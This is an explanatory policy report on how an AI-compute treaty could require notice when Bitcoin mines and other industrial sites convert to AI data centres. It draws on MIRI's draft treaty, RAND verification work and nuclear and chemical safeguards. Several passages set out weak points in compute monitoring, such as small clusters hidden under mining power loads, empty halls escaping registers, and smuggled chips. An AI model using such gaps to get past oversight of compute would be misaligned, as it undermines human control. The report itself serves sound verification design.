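# Defining a notifiable change of use when industrial sites are converted to AI computing

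## How mines and factories become AI data centres

A notifiable change of use is a change at an existing site that the owner must report under a treaty because the site is becoming, or could soon become, a place for AI computing. No treaty in force contains such a duty, but there are detailed drafts of an agreement to limit or monitor AI computing. Any such agreement would have to deal with sites that predate it, because much new AI capacity is going into places that were previously used for something else. Cryptocurrency mines are the best-documented case in 2026. A rule confined to new construction would miss them, but requiring a report of every alteration at every powered site would overwhelm the treaty's inspectors with trivial changes, such as replaced fans.

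### What an existing site offers

The main attraction of these sites is their electricity supply. A large AI data centre needs tens or hundreds of megawatts (MW); a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). A new site gets that supply only after the utility has studied the request, strengthened its lines where necessary and connected a substation, whose transformers lower the voltage to a level that buildings can use. A working mine or factory already has the power lines and substation, along with cleared land, road access and at least some of the permits.

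The wait for a new power connection can be long. *Bitcoin Miners Cash In as AI Hits a Power Bottleneck* (Shaw, 2026), which reports on a webinar by the asset manager CoinShares, links the miners' run of multi-year AI leases to years-long queues for power. At Moses Lake in Washington State, the mining company Bitfarms, since renamed Keel Infrastructure, put the local waiting list for power at ten years, according to a summary of the *Keel Infrastructure Corp. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. Both figures come from parties with something to sell, and the ten-year figure is for one sought-after district, not an average. But buyers behave as if connections were scarce, and mining executives now describe their business in those terms. "Power is the constraint. Everything else is downstream of it," said Ben Gagnon, Keel's chief executive, in the company's second-quarter results, published in August (Keel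 Infrastructure, 2026).

Conversion avoids the wait for power but not the building work, as Keel's delays show. On the 2025 call, the company expected to finish 18 MW at Moses Lake in December 2026 and the first 50 MW at Panther Creek, in Pennsylvania, by the end of that year. *Bitfarms Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Kearing, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Keel had only just broken ground at Moses Lake and expected to energise it in 2027. Keel did not expect revenue from Panther Creek until early 2028. That site still lacked three environmental permits, so a mine's permits evidently do not all carry over to a data centre.

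### Chips, racks and tenants

Bitcoin miners compete by running candidate blocks of transactions through a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length, until one result falls below a target. A mining ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has circuits only for computing this hash function, so it cannot usefully run an AI model. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many simple calculations at the same time and can be programmed for different jobs, including AI. An AI chip is any processor that can train or run AI models efficiently, whether it is a GPU or another kind, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

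Press reports sometimes confuse GPUs with ASICs. Tully (2026), in *Meet ‘Captain Keel,’ the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*, writes that racks of GPUs generated Bitcoin at Bitfarms, although the industry has used ASICs for that work for more than a decade. The same mistake would matter in a treaty declaration, because GPUs did mine other currencies, notably Ethereum until 2022, and a mine that kept them may already hold AI chips. *Article II*, the definitions article of a draft treaty that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), counts hardware designed for another purpose as AI chips if an owner can effectively repurpose it. That definition could cover an old Ethereum GPU but would not cover a Bitcoin ASIC.

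Data centres mount their computers in racks, which are steel frames about two metres tall. Typical mines and AI halls differ in power density, the electrical power that each rack draws, measured in kilowatts (kW). A typical mine is a shed or a row of shipping containers with thousands of ASICs on shelves, each drawing three or four kW and cooled by its own fans. The machines exchange very little data, so an ordinary internet connection is enough, and the operator can switch them off for an hour when electricity is expensive and lose only that hour's income. In an AI hall, the chips work on one problem together and need very fast links to one another, so they sit close together. A single rack of recent NVIDIA hardware can draw more than 100 kW, which requires liquid cooling and much heavier wiring. Tenants also expect the hall to run without interruption, so it usually has backup power, which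 a mine does without. Converting a mine into an AI hall can therefore mean rebuilding the interior.

Ownership differs too. A miner may run its own machines (self-mining) or look after customers' machines (hosting, or hosted mining). The AI equivalent of hosting is colocation, in which the landlord supplies the hall, power and cooling, and the tenant brings the computers. Gagnon told analysts that Keel would also consider leasing only powered land, on which the tenant builds, or a powered shell, a finished building with electricity that the tenant fits out. Keel is not pursuing the remaining model, in which the site owner buys the chips and rents out computing time. So the company that holds the land and the grid connection may never own an AI chip, and may not know exactly which chips its tenant has installed.

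### Measuring computing capacity

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them would mislead. The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one such chip, which *Article II* sets at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The same article gives a second route to the unit through a score named Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

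TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The H100 performs 495 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, and 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher just by using less precise numbers. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both. The draft also specifies "non-sparse" operations. Manufacturers often advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data, which for the H100 is about double the non-sparse speed.

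A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its TPP divided by 15,840. NVIDIA's later B200 performs roughly 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 40,000, or about 2.5 H100-equivalents. A Bitcoin ASIC has no multiply-accumulate circuits, so it counts as zero H100-equivalents however much electricity it uses.

*Article II* would cover any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, or a TPP of 253,440, whether the chips share a location or work together over a network. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be exactly at the threshold and therefore not covered, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under the treaty. A treaty with a threshold this low is a low-threshold agreement, while a high-threshold agreement would cover only the use of thousands of AI chips for months.

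An H100 draws up to 0.7 kW, and a reasonable allowance is 1.4 kW including its share of the server and cooling. Sixteen H100s therefore need about 22 kW, as much as six modern mining machines, while the 18 MW at Moses Lake could power nearly 13,000 H100s.

A site's power rating is a poor guide to what it contains. *HIVE Digital Technologies Transforms Bitcoin Mining into AI Powerhouse in Sweden* (Miller, 2026) describes a plan to turn a 32 MW Bitcoin mine in Boden into a liquid-cooled hall for about 2,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Even at 2 kW each, the GPUs would draw only 4 MW, an eighth of the supply. They may be a first phase, or mining may continue beside them, and the power rating alone doesn't show which.

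### The scale of the shift in 2026

Alexandre Schmidt of CoinShares estimates that listed Bitcoin miners earn about a third of their revenue from hosting AI customers, and that the share could reach half by the end of 2026. Daodu (2026) reported the estimate in November in *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI*. Because it measures revenue, it is a poor guide to how much land or power has switched to AI. It also averages very different companies. In August, the chief executive of HIVE, which owns the Boden site, described the business as 10% AI and 90% mining.

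Among the companies with published figures here, Core Scientific, a Texas-based miner, has moved furthest from mining to AI colocation. In the third quarter of 2025, colocation brought in $15 million of its $81.1 million revenue, while self-mining brought in $57.4 million and hosted mining $8.7 million. A year later, colocation's share had risen from under a fifth to more than nine-tenths, or $215.4 million of $232.9 million, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). The company was billing tenants for 485 MW at the end of September, but Core Scientific (2026) had reported leases for about 1.1 GW in July, so more than half of the leased power had yet to produce rent. PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) reports that the company will leave Bitcoin mining altogether by 31 December. CleanSpark,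 another miner, has signed an AI lease worth $6.6 billion.

Keel, formerly Bitfarms, is at an earlier stage. According to Tully, Gagnon concluded in late 2023 that Bitfarms' power supplies were worth more than its mines, and found a model in March 2024, when Core Scientific agreed to refit a Texas mine for the AI cloud company CoreWeave. On 1 April 2026 Bitfarms became Keel Infrastructure and moved its legal home from Canada to the United States. By August it had dismantled all its American mining operations to make way for "HPC" (high-performance computing) construction. Company filings use this term for AI as well as other work, such as scientific simulation.

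*What Does Keel Infrastructure Do?* (Sean, 2026) uses Keel's quarterly filing to describe its position, and Keel Infrastructure's *Investor Overview* defines the categories.

| Keel's power at 30 September 2026 | MW |
|---|---|
| Energised: utilities supply it and the site uses it now | 218 |
| Secured: utilities have signed agreements to deliver it later | 438 |
| Expansion: the request is still under study | 1,521 |
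| Data centre under construction at Moses Lake | 18 |
| HPC capacity in service and earning revenue | 0 |

The first three rows add up to the 2.2 GW "pipeline" in Keel's publicity. Headlines about gigawatts of former mines turning to AI usually use pipeline figures like this one. The last two rows cover what exists or is under construction, and Keel had signed no leases by early November. The company still runs a small mining business in Québec, so its sites are at several different stages.

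In June 2026 SWI Group (2026), an investment company listed in Amsterdam, announced that it had paid $500 million for a stake in Genesis Digital Assets, a privately held miner with 15 facilities and 1.3 GW of energised or approved grid connections, mostly in the United States. SWI intends to move the sites from mining to AI and other high-performance computing, using the expertise of its wholly owned data-centre developer, AiOnX. SWI's founder, Max-Hervé George, called power connectivity "the most valuable commodity in digital infrastructure today".

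Amir (2026), in *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*, names AiOnX as the buyer, whereas the announcement names its parent, SWI. According to the announcement, SWI holds about 38.3% of Genesis's shares, a figure that IPE Real Assets repeats, and 77.2% by value of the liquidation preference, which is the sum that preferred shareholders collect first if the company is sold or wound up. The 77.2% is a claim on money and does not show that SWI controls three-quarters of the company. The distinction matters for a treaty because someone has to file the notice, and a shareholder with 38.3% may lack the power to order the conversion it has announced.

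### Other sites, and the drafting problem

Mines dominate the public record partly because many belong to listed companies, which must publish accounts every quarter, while private factory owners do not have to. Yet factories can have strong grid connections and large clear floors, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put a very large cluster into a former appliance factory in Memphis. Aluminium smelters have an even more attractive power supply, since a big one draws hundreds of megawatts day and night. Warehouses have plenty of floor, but their supply is usually sized for lighting and forklift chargers, so they would need a new connection before they could hold a large cluster. Many ordinary commercial buildings could, however, supply the 22 kW needed for sixteen H100s.

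These conversions are hard to define in law because the most durable features of a site are the least useful for telling how it is used. The grid connection and outer walls can stay the same while everything inside changes. The plan at Boden is to refit an existing mine. Elsewhere, less of the old site survives. A Core Scientific release carried by Business Wire refers to mining assets "committed to demolition" as facilities changed over to colocation. In either case, the utility may go on delivering the same megawatts to the same substation, and an inspector who compared only the site's address, owner and power supply with last year's declaration could find no change to report.

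It is also hard to decide when a conversion should become notifiable. When SWI bought into Genesis, the sites' new purpose was public, but they were still mines. By August 2026, Keel's American sites were no longer mines but had no AI data centre in service. Under a definition that applies only once AI chips arrive, neither company would have had anything to notify at those dates. A definition based on announced intentions would cover Genesis because of a press release alone.

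## Decide what the notice has to reveal

Whether Genesis or Keel should have reported anything depends on what inspectors want to learn from a notice. They might want to keep an inventory of AI chips accurate, get early warning of new computing capacity, or learn about standby capacity, meaning sites their owners have prepared for AI chips that have not arrived. Each purpose favours a different trigger, so a drafter has to settle the purpose first.

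### Three purposes and the triggers they favour

An inventory records how many AI chips there are, where they are and who holds them. Chips arriving or leaving make it out of date, but building work does not, so the natural trigger for a notice is a movement of chips. False alarms are rare because chips are easy to count and carry serial numbers. The drawback is that the notice comes late, when the hall is finished and the chips are on their way.

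Early warning requires notice of an event well before that. Inspectors want time to visit, fit cameras and ask questions, and other governments may want to object while the building is half finished. The event could be a lease with an AI tenant, a request for more power, an order for cooling equipment or the start of construction. The earlier the event, the more often the project later changes or is cancelled. Based on Keel's figures for September 2026, a duty to report every request for power would have covered 1,521 MW that utilities were still studying, compared with 18 MW for a duty to report the start of construction. Keel's dates also slipped, so an early notice would need updates.

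A site can have standby capacity for years. An empty hall with power, liquid cooling and network cabling does no computing, but its owner could start using it soon after chips arrive, whereas a bare mine would need a long rebuild. If the notice is meant to reveal standby capacity, physical readiness should trigger it, whatever the owner says about the hall's future and whether or not anyone has ordered chips. Chemical-weapons inspectors face a similar problem with plants on standby.

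The table applies the three purposes to an invented 18 MW mine whose owner leases it to an AI company.

| Stage of the conversion | Inventory | Early warning | Standby capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner signs the lease | No notice | Notice | No notice |
| Contractors strip out the mine and start building | No notice | Update | No notice |
| Hall is ready but empty | No notice | Update | Notice |
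| AI chips arrive | Notice | Too late | Update |

If the AI company pulls out after the hall is ready, the owner may report that the project is over. Under an early-warning rule, the site could then drop off the inspectors' list even though the hall is still there, whereas a standby rule would keep it listed.

### What MIRI's draft treaty covers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, set out a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft is detailed enough to test against these purposes. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs, the computations that create AI models. A Coalition Technical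 Body would receive declarations and coordinate inspections.

Article II uses the same H100-equivalent unit and the same threshold of 16 as the draft that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Chips in different places also count as one cluster if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so this test should not catch ordinary users.

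The threshold of 16 follows from the draft's limits on training, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic in a run. A run above 10²² FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and the draft prohibits new runs above 10²⁴. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume that a real run achieves half of that:

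16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that rate, the owner of sixteen unmonitored H100s could evade the approval rule by reaching 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days. Completing a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years. A thousand H100s would reach the prohibited level in under 12 days, and ten thousand in little more than one day.

Article V uses the definition to impose duties on states. An owner's duty to report would come from the domestic law each state passes to meet those duties.

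- Paragraph 1 obliges each state to keep every covered cluster in a facility that it has declared to the Technical Body and that inspectors can reach.
- Paragraph 2 lets smaller sets of chips stay elsewhere, provided nobody links them together or moves them between sites to defeat monitoring.
- Paragraph 5 requires a register of covered clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. It lists the location, type, quantity, interconnections and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and the state must update it at least every 90 days.
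- Paragraph 6 requires at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad. The Technical Body must approve the transfer before it goes ahead, and inspectors may watch.

States also "aim to avoid" housing AI chips with unrelated computers, although according to the commentary this is common today and separating them may cause more trouble than it saves. The aim covers only computers, so it would discourage putting AI chips beside mining ASICs but not beside a smelter's furnaces.

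The register and the transfer notice both support the inventory. The register alone would be slow, since a thousand H100s could finish seven prohibited runs between one 90-day update and the next. The transfer notice does more because it comes before the chips move and gives the Technical Body a veto, but its scope is unclear. Read literally, "any planned transfer of AI chips" includes the sale of a single data-centre GPU, yet under the commentary states need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and don't have to register them all. Any rule based on paragraph 6 should add a minimum quantity.

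### The empty hall

The owner of the hypothetical mine can sign the lease, remove the ASICs, install liquid cooling and finish the hall before any of these duties applies, so the state has nothing to put in its register. Article V requires a covered cluster to be in a declared facility, but it doesn't say how far in advance the state must declare the building. The first compulsory signal is the transfer notice, due 14 days before the chips move, when the building work may already have taken a year or more.

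The draft covers cooling and power equipment in other provisions. Article II defines "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment as well as chips. That term is used in the articles on switching equipment off, surrendering it after a violation and, as a last resort, destroying it. The duties to register and to give notice of transfers use the narrower term "AI chips".

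A good amendment would leave the transfer rule alone and add finished halls to the register once they can power and cool more than a stated amount of AI equipment. Replacing "AI chips" with "AI hardware" in Article V would be worse, because the Technical Body would have to approve shipments of pumps and power supplies, many of which could equally go to a hospital or an office. The wider term also depends on purpose, since it means hardware "for training and running AIs", and the owner of an empty hall might dispute what the hall is for.

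Article VI of the draft already addresses standby capacity in chip factories. It lets the coalition's Executive Council cap annual chip production so that no state can build up enough spare capacity to break out of the treaty quickly. If the owner of a monitored chip factory closes or repurposes it, the Technical Body oversees the change before monitoring ends. This change-of-use rule applies to sites leaving the regime, and the draft has no equivalent for a mine or factory that enters it by converting to AI computing.

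In an appendix on finding hidden chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly refitted it as a data centre. Under this approach, inspectors have to find any refit themselves, and the smelter's owner has no duty to report it. The visits would be easier if the owner had already reported the site's halls and cooling equipment, because inspectors could compare what they found with the last report.

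A standby rule matters because the treaty may not have every chip under control from the start. If it did, the Technical Body could keep a hall empty by refusing chip transfers, and the rule would add paperwork but no security, since an empty hall cannot train anything. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the low estimate is more than enough to fill an 18 MW hall, which would take fewer than 13,000 H100s.

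Withdrawal is another weak point. A state that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its covered clusters, along with other assets that could enable superintelligence. The draft gives chipmaking equipment as an example but does not say whether a finished hall counts. If it does not, a state could build halls openly as a member and keep them when it left.

The duty to file a notice would help even against someone who plans to cheat and will not file. If inspectors find a refitted smelter with no chips inside, the missing notice is a breach and they can act before the chips arrive, whereas without the duty they would have found nothing unlawful.

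### Thousands of chips for months

A treaty could also exempt small clusters. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study how states could check rules on large-scale AI, but do not propose a treaty text. They define large-scale computing as the amount thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months, and a large-scale cluster as one with the computing power of thousands of such chips under one organisation's control, even if spread across many places. They chose this level because checking smaller uses would need more precise methods and might intrude on consumers' computers. They add that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips may be more practical.

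Organisations above the threshold would declare both the large clusters they own and what they use them for. The verifiers would then have four things to check:

1. Organisations have described their computing accurately.
2. That computing complies with the rules.
3. Declared clusters do no large-scale undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a large undeclared cluster.

A change-of-use notice belongs mainly to the fourth check. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check, since a cheat will choose the one easiest to evade.

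They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices: taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power draw. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. In an empty hall, chip features, taps and sensors have nothing to measure. But electricians and builders may well know what kind of hall they are fitting out, so the layers that rely on people could reveal standby capacity even without a duty to notify.

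Baker and colleagues list the measures closest to a site-change notice as supplements to the six layers, and consider them too limited or too easy to evade by themselves. One is design information verification, borrowed from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors check a building's plans and visit during construction to make sure that it has no hidden rooms. Another is a search of suspect sites for undeclared clusters. Design checks suit conversions well because hidden rooms are easier to find before the walls are closed. But inspectors can make these checks only if they know that the building is to be an AI data centre. For a converted mine, an early-warning notice would give them that information.

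Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, catalogue methods for locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run and confirming that tests of AI models are genuine. They recommend monitoring both data centres and chips, but expect chips to be the more reliable target because few companies make them and secret data centres may be hard to find. Even fairly small data centres may need monitoring because developers are getting better at distributed training, which uses several sites to train one model. Sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run.

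Scher and Thiergart also suggest excluding some data centres from monitoring, possibly because they have few AI chips, once inspectors have confirmed the owners' reports. Any such exclusion has to be temporary for a site that might convert. A mine with no AI chips would qualify today, and unless the owner must report a change, it could remain exempt long after the chips arrive.

Koopmanschap and Barten grouped the measures in eight proposals from 2024 and 2025, including the three just described. None of the groups is for notices of a change at a site. The nearest are registries of chip locations, reports on computing use and monitoring of power consumption. A duty to give such notice could still be inside one of the groups, because they are broad and one proposal alone contains about a hundred measures. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification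 most likely to fail as thresholds drop, and a site-change notice would contribute to that part.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that its operator can later prove what the machines were doing. It does not cover undeclared computers. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors under an agreement would very probably know about the large clusters, but cheats might keep small secret ones for research. If so, a duty to report conversions would add most to what inspectors know about small sites.

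### What a site's power can reveal

The low-threshold agreement is based on the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the high-threshold one on the scale that Baker and colleagues study. The calculations below use 5,000 H100s for "several thousand".

Electricity is the obvious thing to measure at a former mine or factory, because the utility already meters it. The table uses 0.7 kW for the bare chip, 1.4 kW to allow for the server and cooling, and the round figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

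| H100s | At 0.7 kW each | At 1 kW each | At 1.4 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 16 kW | 22 kW |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 1 MW | 1.4 MW |
| 5,000 | 3.5 MW | 5 MW | 7 MW |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 10 MW | 14 MW |

Even on the highest allowance, sixteen H100s would use about an eighth of one per cent of an 18 MW supply. An operator could free enough power for them by switching off six mining machines, and the site's meter would show no change. Newer chips make the problem worse, because one standard server with eight of NVIDIA's B200s has about 20 H100-equivalents, which puts it over the low threshold, yet it draws only about 14 kW. The building might not look different either. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that even 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and many mines consist of rows of containers. Under the low-threshold agreement, a site-level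 power trigger would therefore either miss the clusters that matter or require a notice from almost every business.

Five thousand H100s would take up to 7 MW, well over a third of the same 18 MW supply. Power is informative at this scale, but the site's total consumption is the wrong figure. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the size of a load does not distinguish AI from mining, citing a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A useful trigger would instead measure the power available to halls that can house AI equipment. For the rest of the site, a miner could show that the machines are mining, since Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can check mining results quickly and with near certainty.

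Outside monitoring would not reliably confirm such a report. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as useful for international checks at 10,000 H100-equivalents but not at 1,000, and a site with several thousand falls between those ratings. In a test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below that size. The remaining option is to visit sites, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes as possible now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Notices that identify which sites have changed would help inspectors who can make only a limited number of visits.

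Power is most useful for deciding which owners need not report. With B200 servers, a 1 MW supply can run about 1,400 H100-equivalents, ignoring cooling. A high-threshold agreement that starts at 2,000 H100-equivalents could therefore exempt every site below 1 MW, although the drafters would have to lower the 1 MW limit as chips become more efficient. Under the low-threshold agreement, the same calculation gives a limit of about 11 kW, which is what some home car chargers draw, so the exemption would cover almost no commercial buildings.

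## What nuclear and chemical treaties count as a notifiable change

Two international regimes already oblige states to report changes at sites under inspection. Under nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and governs what happens to the plants that made them. The nuclear rules usually allow an operator to make changes if it reports them, but a state needs the approval of the Convention's members to convert a former weapons plant.

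### The nuclear test

Most safeguards agreements follow INFCIRC/153, a model that the IAEA published in 1972. Before nuclear material arrives at a new plant, the state sends the IAEA "design information", which covers the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, how the material moves through the plant, and how the operator accounts for it. IAEA staff use this to decide where to measure the material, where to put cameras and seals, and when the operator should take inventory.

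For later changes, paragraph 45 requires the state to send design information on any "modification relevant for safeguards purposes" early enough for the IAEA to adjust its procedures. A modification is relevant if it affects the inspectors' work, whatever its cost or size. The operator would not have to report a new canteen roof, for example, but would have to report a new storeroom door, because someone could use it to take material out without passing the cameras.

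Applied to AI, this test would catch some very small alterations. Two separate halls with ten H100s each would each fall below Scher and colleagues' threshold of 16. But their draft counts chips on fast links as one cluster, so running a single fast cable between the halls would create a covered cluster of 20.

The drawback is that an operator needs to know how the inspectors work to tell which modifications are relevant. Paragraph 45 does not list modifications or set a notice period in days. Which modifications are relevant can also change while the plant stays the same, because paragraph 47 provides for the IAEA to re-examine design information when safeguards technology develops or inspectors gain experience.

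### Where the detail goes

The model agreement leaves the detail to Subsidiary Arrangements, in which the IAEA and the state specify how the procedures will work. They can jointly revise these without amending the safeguards agreement. The part that covers a single plant, called a facility attachment, can name the modifications that need advance notice. The IAEA does not normally publish facility attachments, which describe working plants in detail.

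An attachment binds the state, so domestic law has to pass the duties on to the operator. In Britain the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does this through "particular safeguard provisions", a set of rules for one plant that it works out with the operator. ONR's *Technical Assessment Guide Safeguards* also contains a public list of changes that may be relevant to safeguards:

- the plant's capacity and throughput, and the category, form and use of its nuclear material;
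- its stage of life, for example a move from operation to shutdown;
- the flow of material through the plant;
- the system of accounting and control, including stocktaking;
- the methods of measuring and analysing the material.

The list, which is not exhaustive, includes a new way of weighing material, so an operator can make a reportable change without altering the building. The equivalent at an AI site would be replacing a power meter or network sensor that inspectors rely on.

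Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own inspectors and rules. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires the European Commission to draw up two lists for each larger installation after consulting the operator: one of changes that need advance notice and one of the installation's essential equipment. For small holders, the Commission can issue a single decision to several operators and omit both lists.

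The dividing line between large and small is one effective kilogram, a unit that plays much the same part as the H100-equivalent. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

Enrichment is the share of uranium made up of the isotopes that sustain a chain reaction most easily. At 5%, a typical level for reactor fuel, 400 kg of uranium makes one effective kilogram, since 400 × 0.05² = 1. At 90%, about 1.2 kg is enough. Both units let a regulator set one threshold for things that differ greatly in usefulness.

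### Two tiers of notice

American law divides modifications to nuclear plants into two tiers under section 75.10 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (FindLaw's text, as of January 2025). If the plant's licence or certificate conditions describe a type of modification, the operator must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at least 180 days before starting it, although the NRC can accept less notice in an emergency. The operator reports any other relevant modification after completing it, along with the next inventory change report (a routine statement of nuclear material gained or lost), so this deadline depends on when that report is due.

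This arrangement gives operators certainty because they can look up in the licence which modifications need six months' notice. But whoever writes the licence has to foresee the important ones. An unlisted new technique falls into the lower tier, however much it matters to inspectors.

Euratom and Britain also separate changes that need advance notice from those that operators can report afterwards. The new Euratom regulation has applied since 6 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025), and amended British regulations took effect in July 2026 (ONR, *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties*, 2026). In both systems, the rules for a particular plant can require earlier notice than the general deadlines below.

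| Rules | Change | When the operator must report it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Type of modification described in the licence | At least 180 days before work starts |
| United States | Other relevant modification | With the first inventory change report after completion |
| Euratom | Significant change of purpose, type or layout | On taking the decision, and at least 20 days before work starts |
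| Euratom | Other change | Within 30 days after completion |
| Britain | Change of facility type | In three stages, beginning with the decision |
| Britain | Other change | Within 23 days, counting from the day of completion |

Britain's 23-day deadline for operators is a compromise. Britain has 30 days to report a change to the IAEA, and operators used to have the same 30 days to report it to ONR, which could leave ONR no time to check what they sent. The government proposed 15 days. Some operators objected that internal approval takes time and that they don't always know of a change long in advance. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026), its response to the consultation, settled on 23 days, which gives ONR one working week. If an AI treaty required owners to report to their government and the government to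 report to the treaty's technical body, the owners' deadline would also have to be shorter than the government's.

When a British operator decides to change a facility's type, it sends preliminary information immediately, the final design at least 200 days before work starts, and a description of the plant as built at least 200 days before nuclear material arrives. The government first proposed to apply this procedure much more widely. Its consultation draft of *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) defined a "repurposed facility" as one with a new purpose or type, a new category of nuclear material, or a different design capacity or maximum inventory. Under that wording, an operator who wanted to add storage racks might have had to wait 200 days.

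Several respondents asked what "repurposing" meant, and the government limited it to a change in the type of facility, such as a fuel fabrication plant becoming a store. An operator can often recognise such a change from the paperwork, because the regulations have a separate questionnaire for each of nine types. The boundary is not perfectly clear, because the government's other example is a store becoming a waste-processing plant, and waste processing isn't one of the nine types. ONR's guides also still refer in places to a change of "type or purpose".

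An AI treaty should require advance notice of increases in capacity rather than copy the narrower definition. A data centre that grows from 1,000 H100s to 10,000 is still a data centre, but it could complete a prohibited training run ten times as fast. The treaty should exempt small increases so that owners don't have to report every extra server.

### A converted mine would be a new facility

All these rules on modifications depend on inspectors already having a description of the plant. A Bitcoin mine that has never held an AI chip has no declared baseline and no inspection procedures to adjust. In nuclear terms, converting it to AI would be closer to setting up a new facility than to modifying an old one.

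Nuclear reporting duties begin before a facility is built. Euratom's rules cover an installation from the planning stage and count anyone planning to set one up as an operator. The operator of a larger installation sends a preliminary declaration once it has settled the main design options. Basic details, such as the owner, location, purpose and capacity, are due by the first application for a construction licence, and the complete declaration is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. Internationally, modified Code 3.1 requires states to report a new facility when they decide to build it.

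If an AI treaty used the same approach, an owner would have to report a conversion well before any chips were shipped. Scher and colleagues' draft guarantees only 14 days' notice, through its rule on chip transfers. The treaty could use a test like the one in paragraph 45 for sites already on its register, where inspectors have a baseline and a change can disrupt their arrangements. But for an unregistered site, such as a mine, it would need a separate duty to report, tied to the decision to convert or to the start of work.

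ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* explains that a nuclear plant can count as "closed-down" even if it has never operated and holds no nuclear material. Inspections continue because the operator could still start the plant without telling anyone. They stop only when ONR has confirmed that the plant is "decommissioned for safeguards purposes", meaning that the operator has removed its essential equipment or made it unusable. Until then, inspectors can judge from the state of that equipment how much time and money a restart would take.

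This is the best nuclear precedent for a rule on standby capacity. To take a finished hall off the register, the owner would first have to remove or disable enough of the cooling and electrical equipment that the hall could not be restarted quickly. Drafters would have to decide which equipment is essential, and the list should leave out anything the building needs for ordinary purposes, such as lighting circuits.

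### Converting a chemical weapons plant

The chemical rules treat conversion as a project that needs approval. They are in Part V, section D, of the Convention's Verification Annex, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes. OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* sets out the procedure for a plant that is not already in peaceful use:

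1. The state submits a request within 30 days of deciding to convert the plant. It must justify the conversion, describe the buildings and equipment involved, and explain how it will prevent "standby chemical weapons production capability".
2. Inspectors visit within 90 days and check the information in the request.
3. The Conference of the member states decides, on the recommendation of the smaller Executive Council. If any member objects, consultations can last up to 90 days.
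4. If the Conference approves, the conditions go into a facility agreement, which is due within another 90 days. Conversion cannot begin before then.
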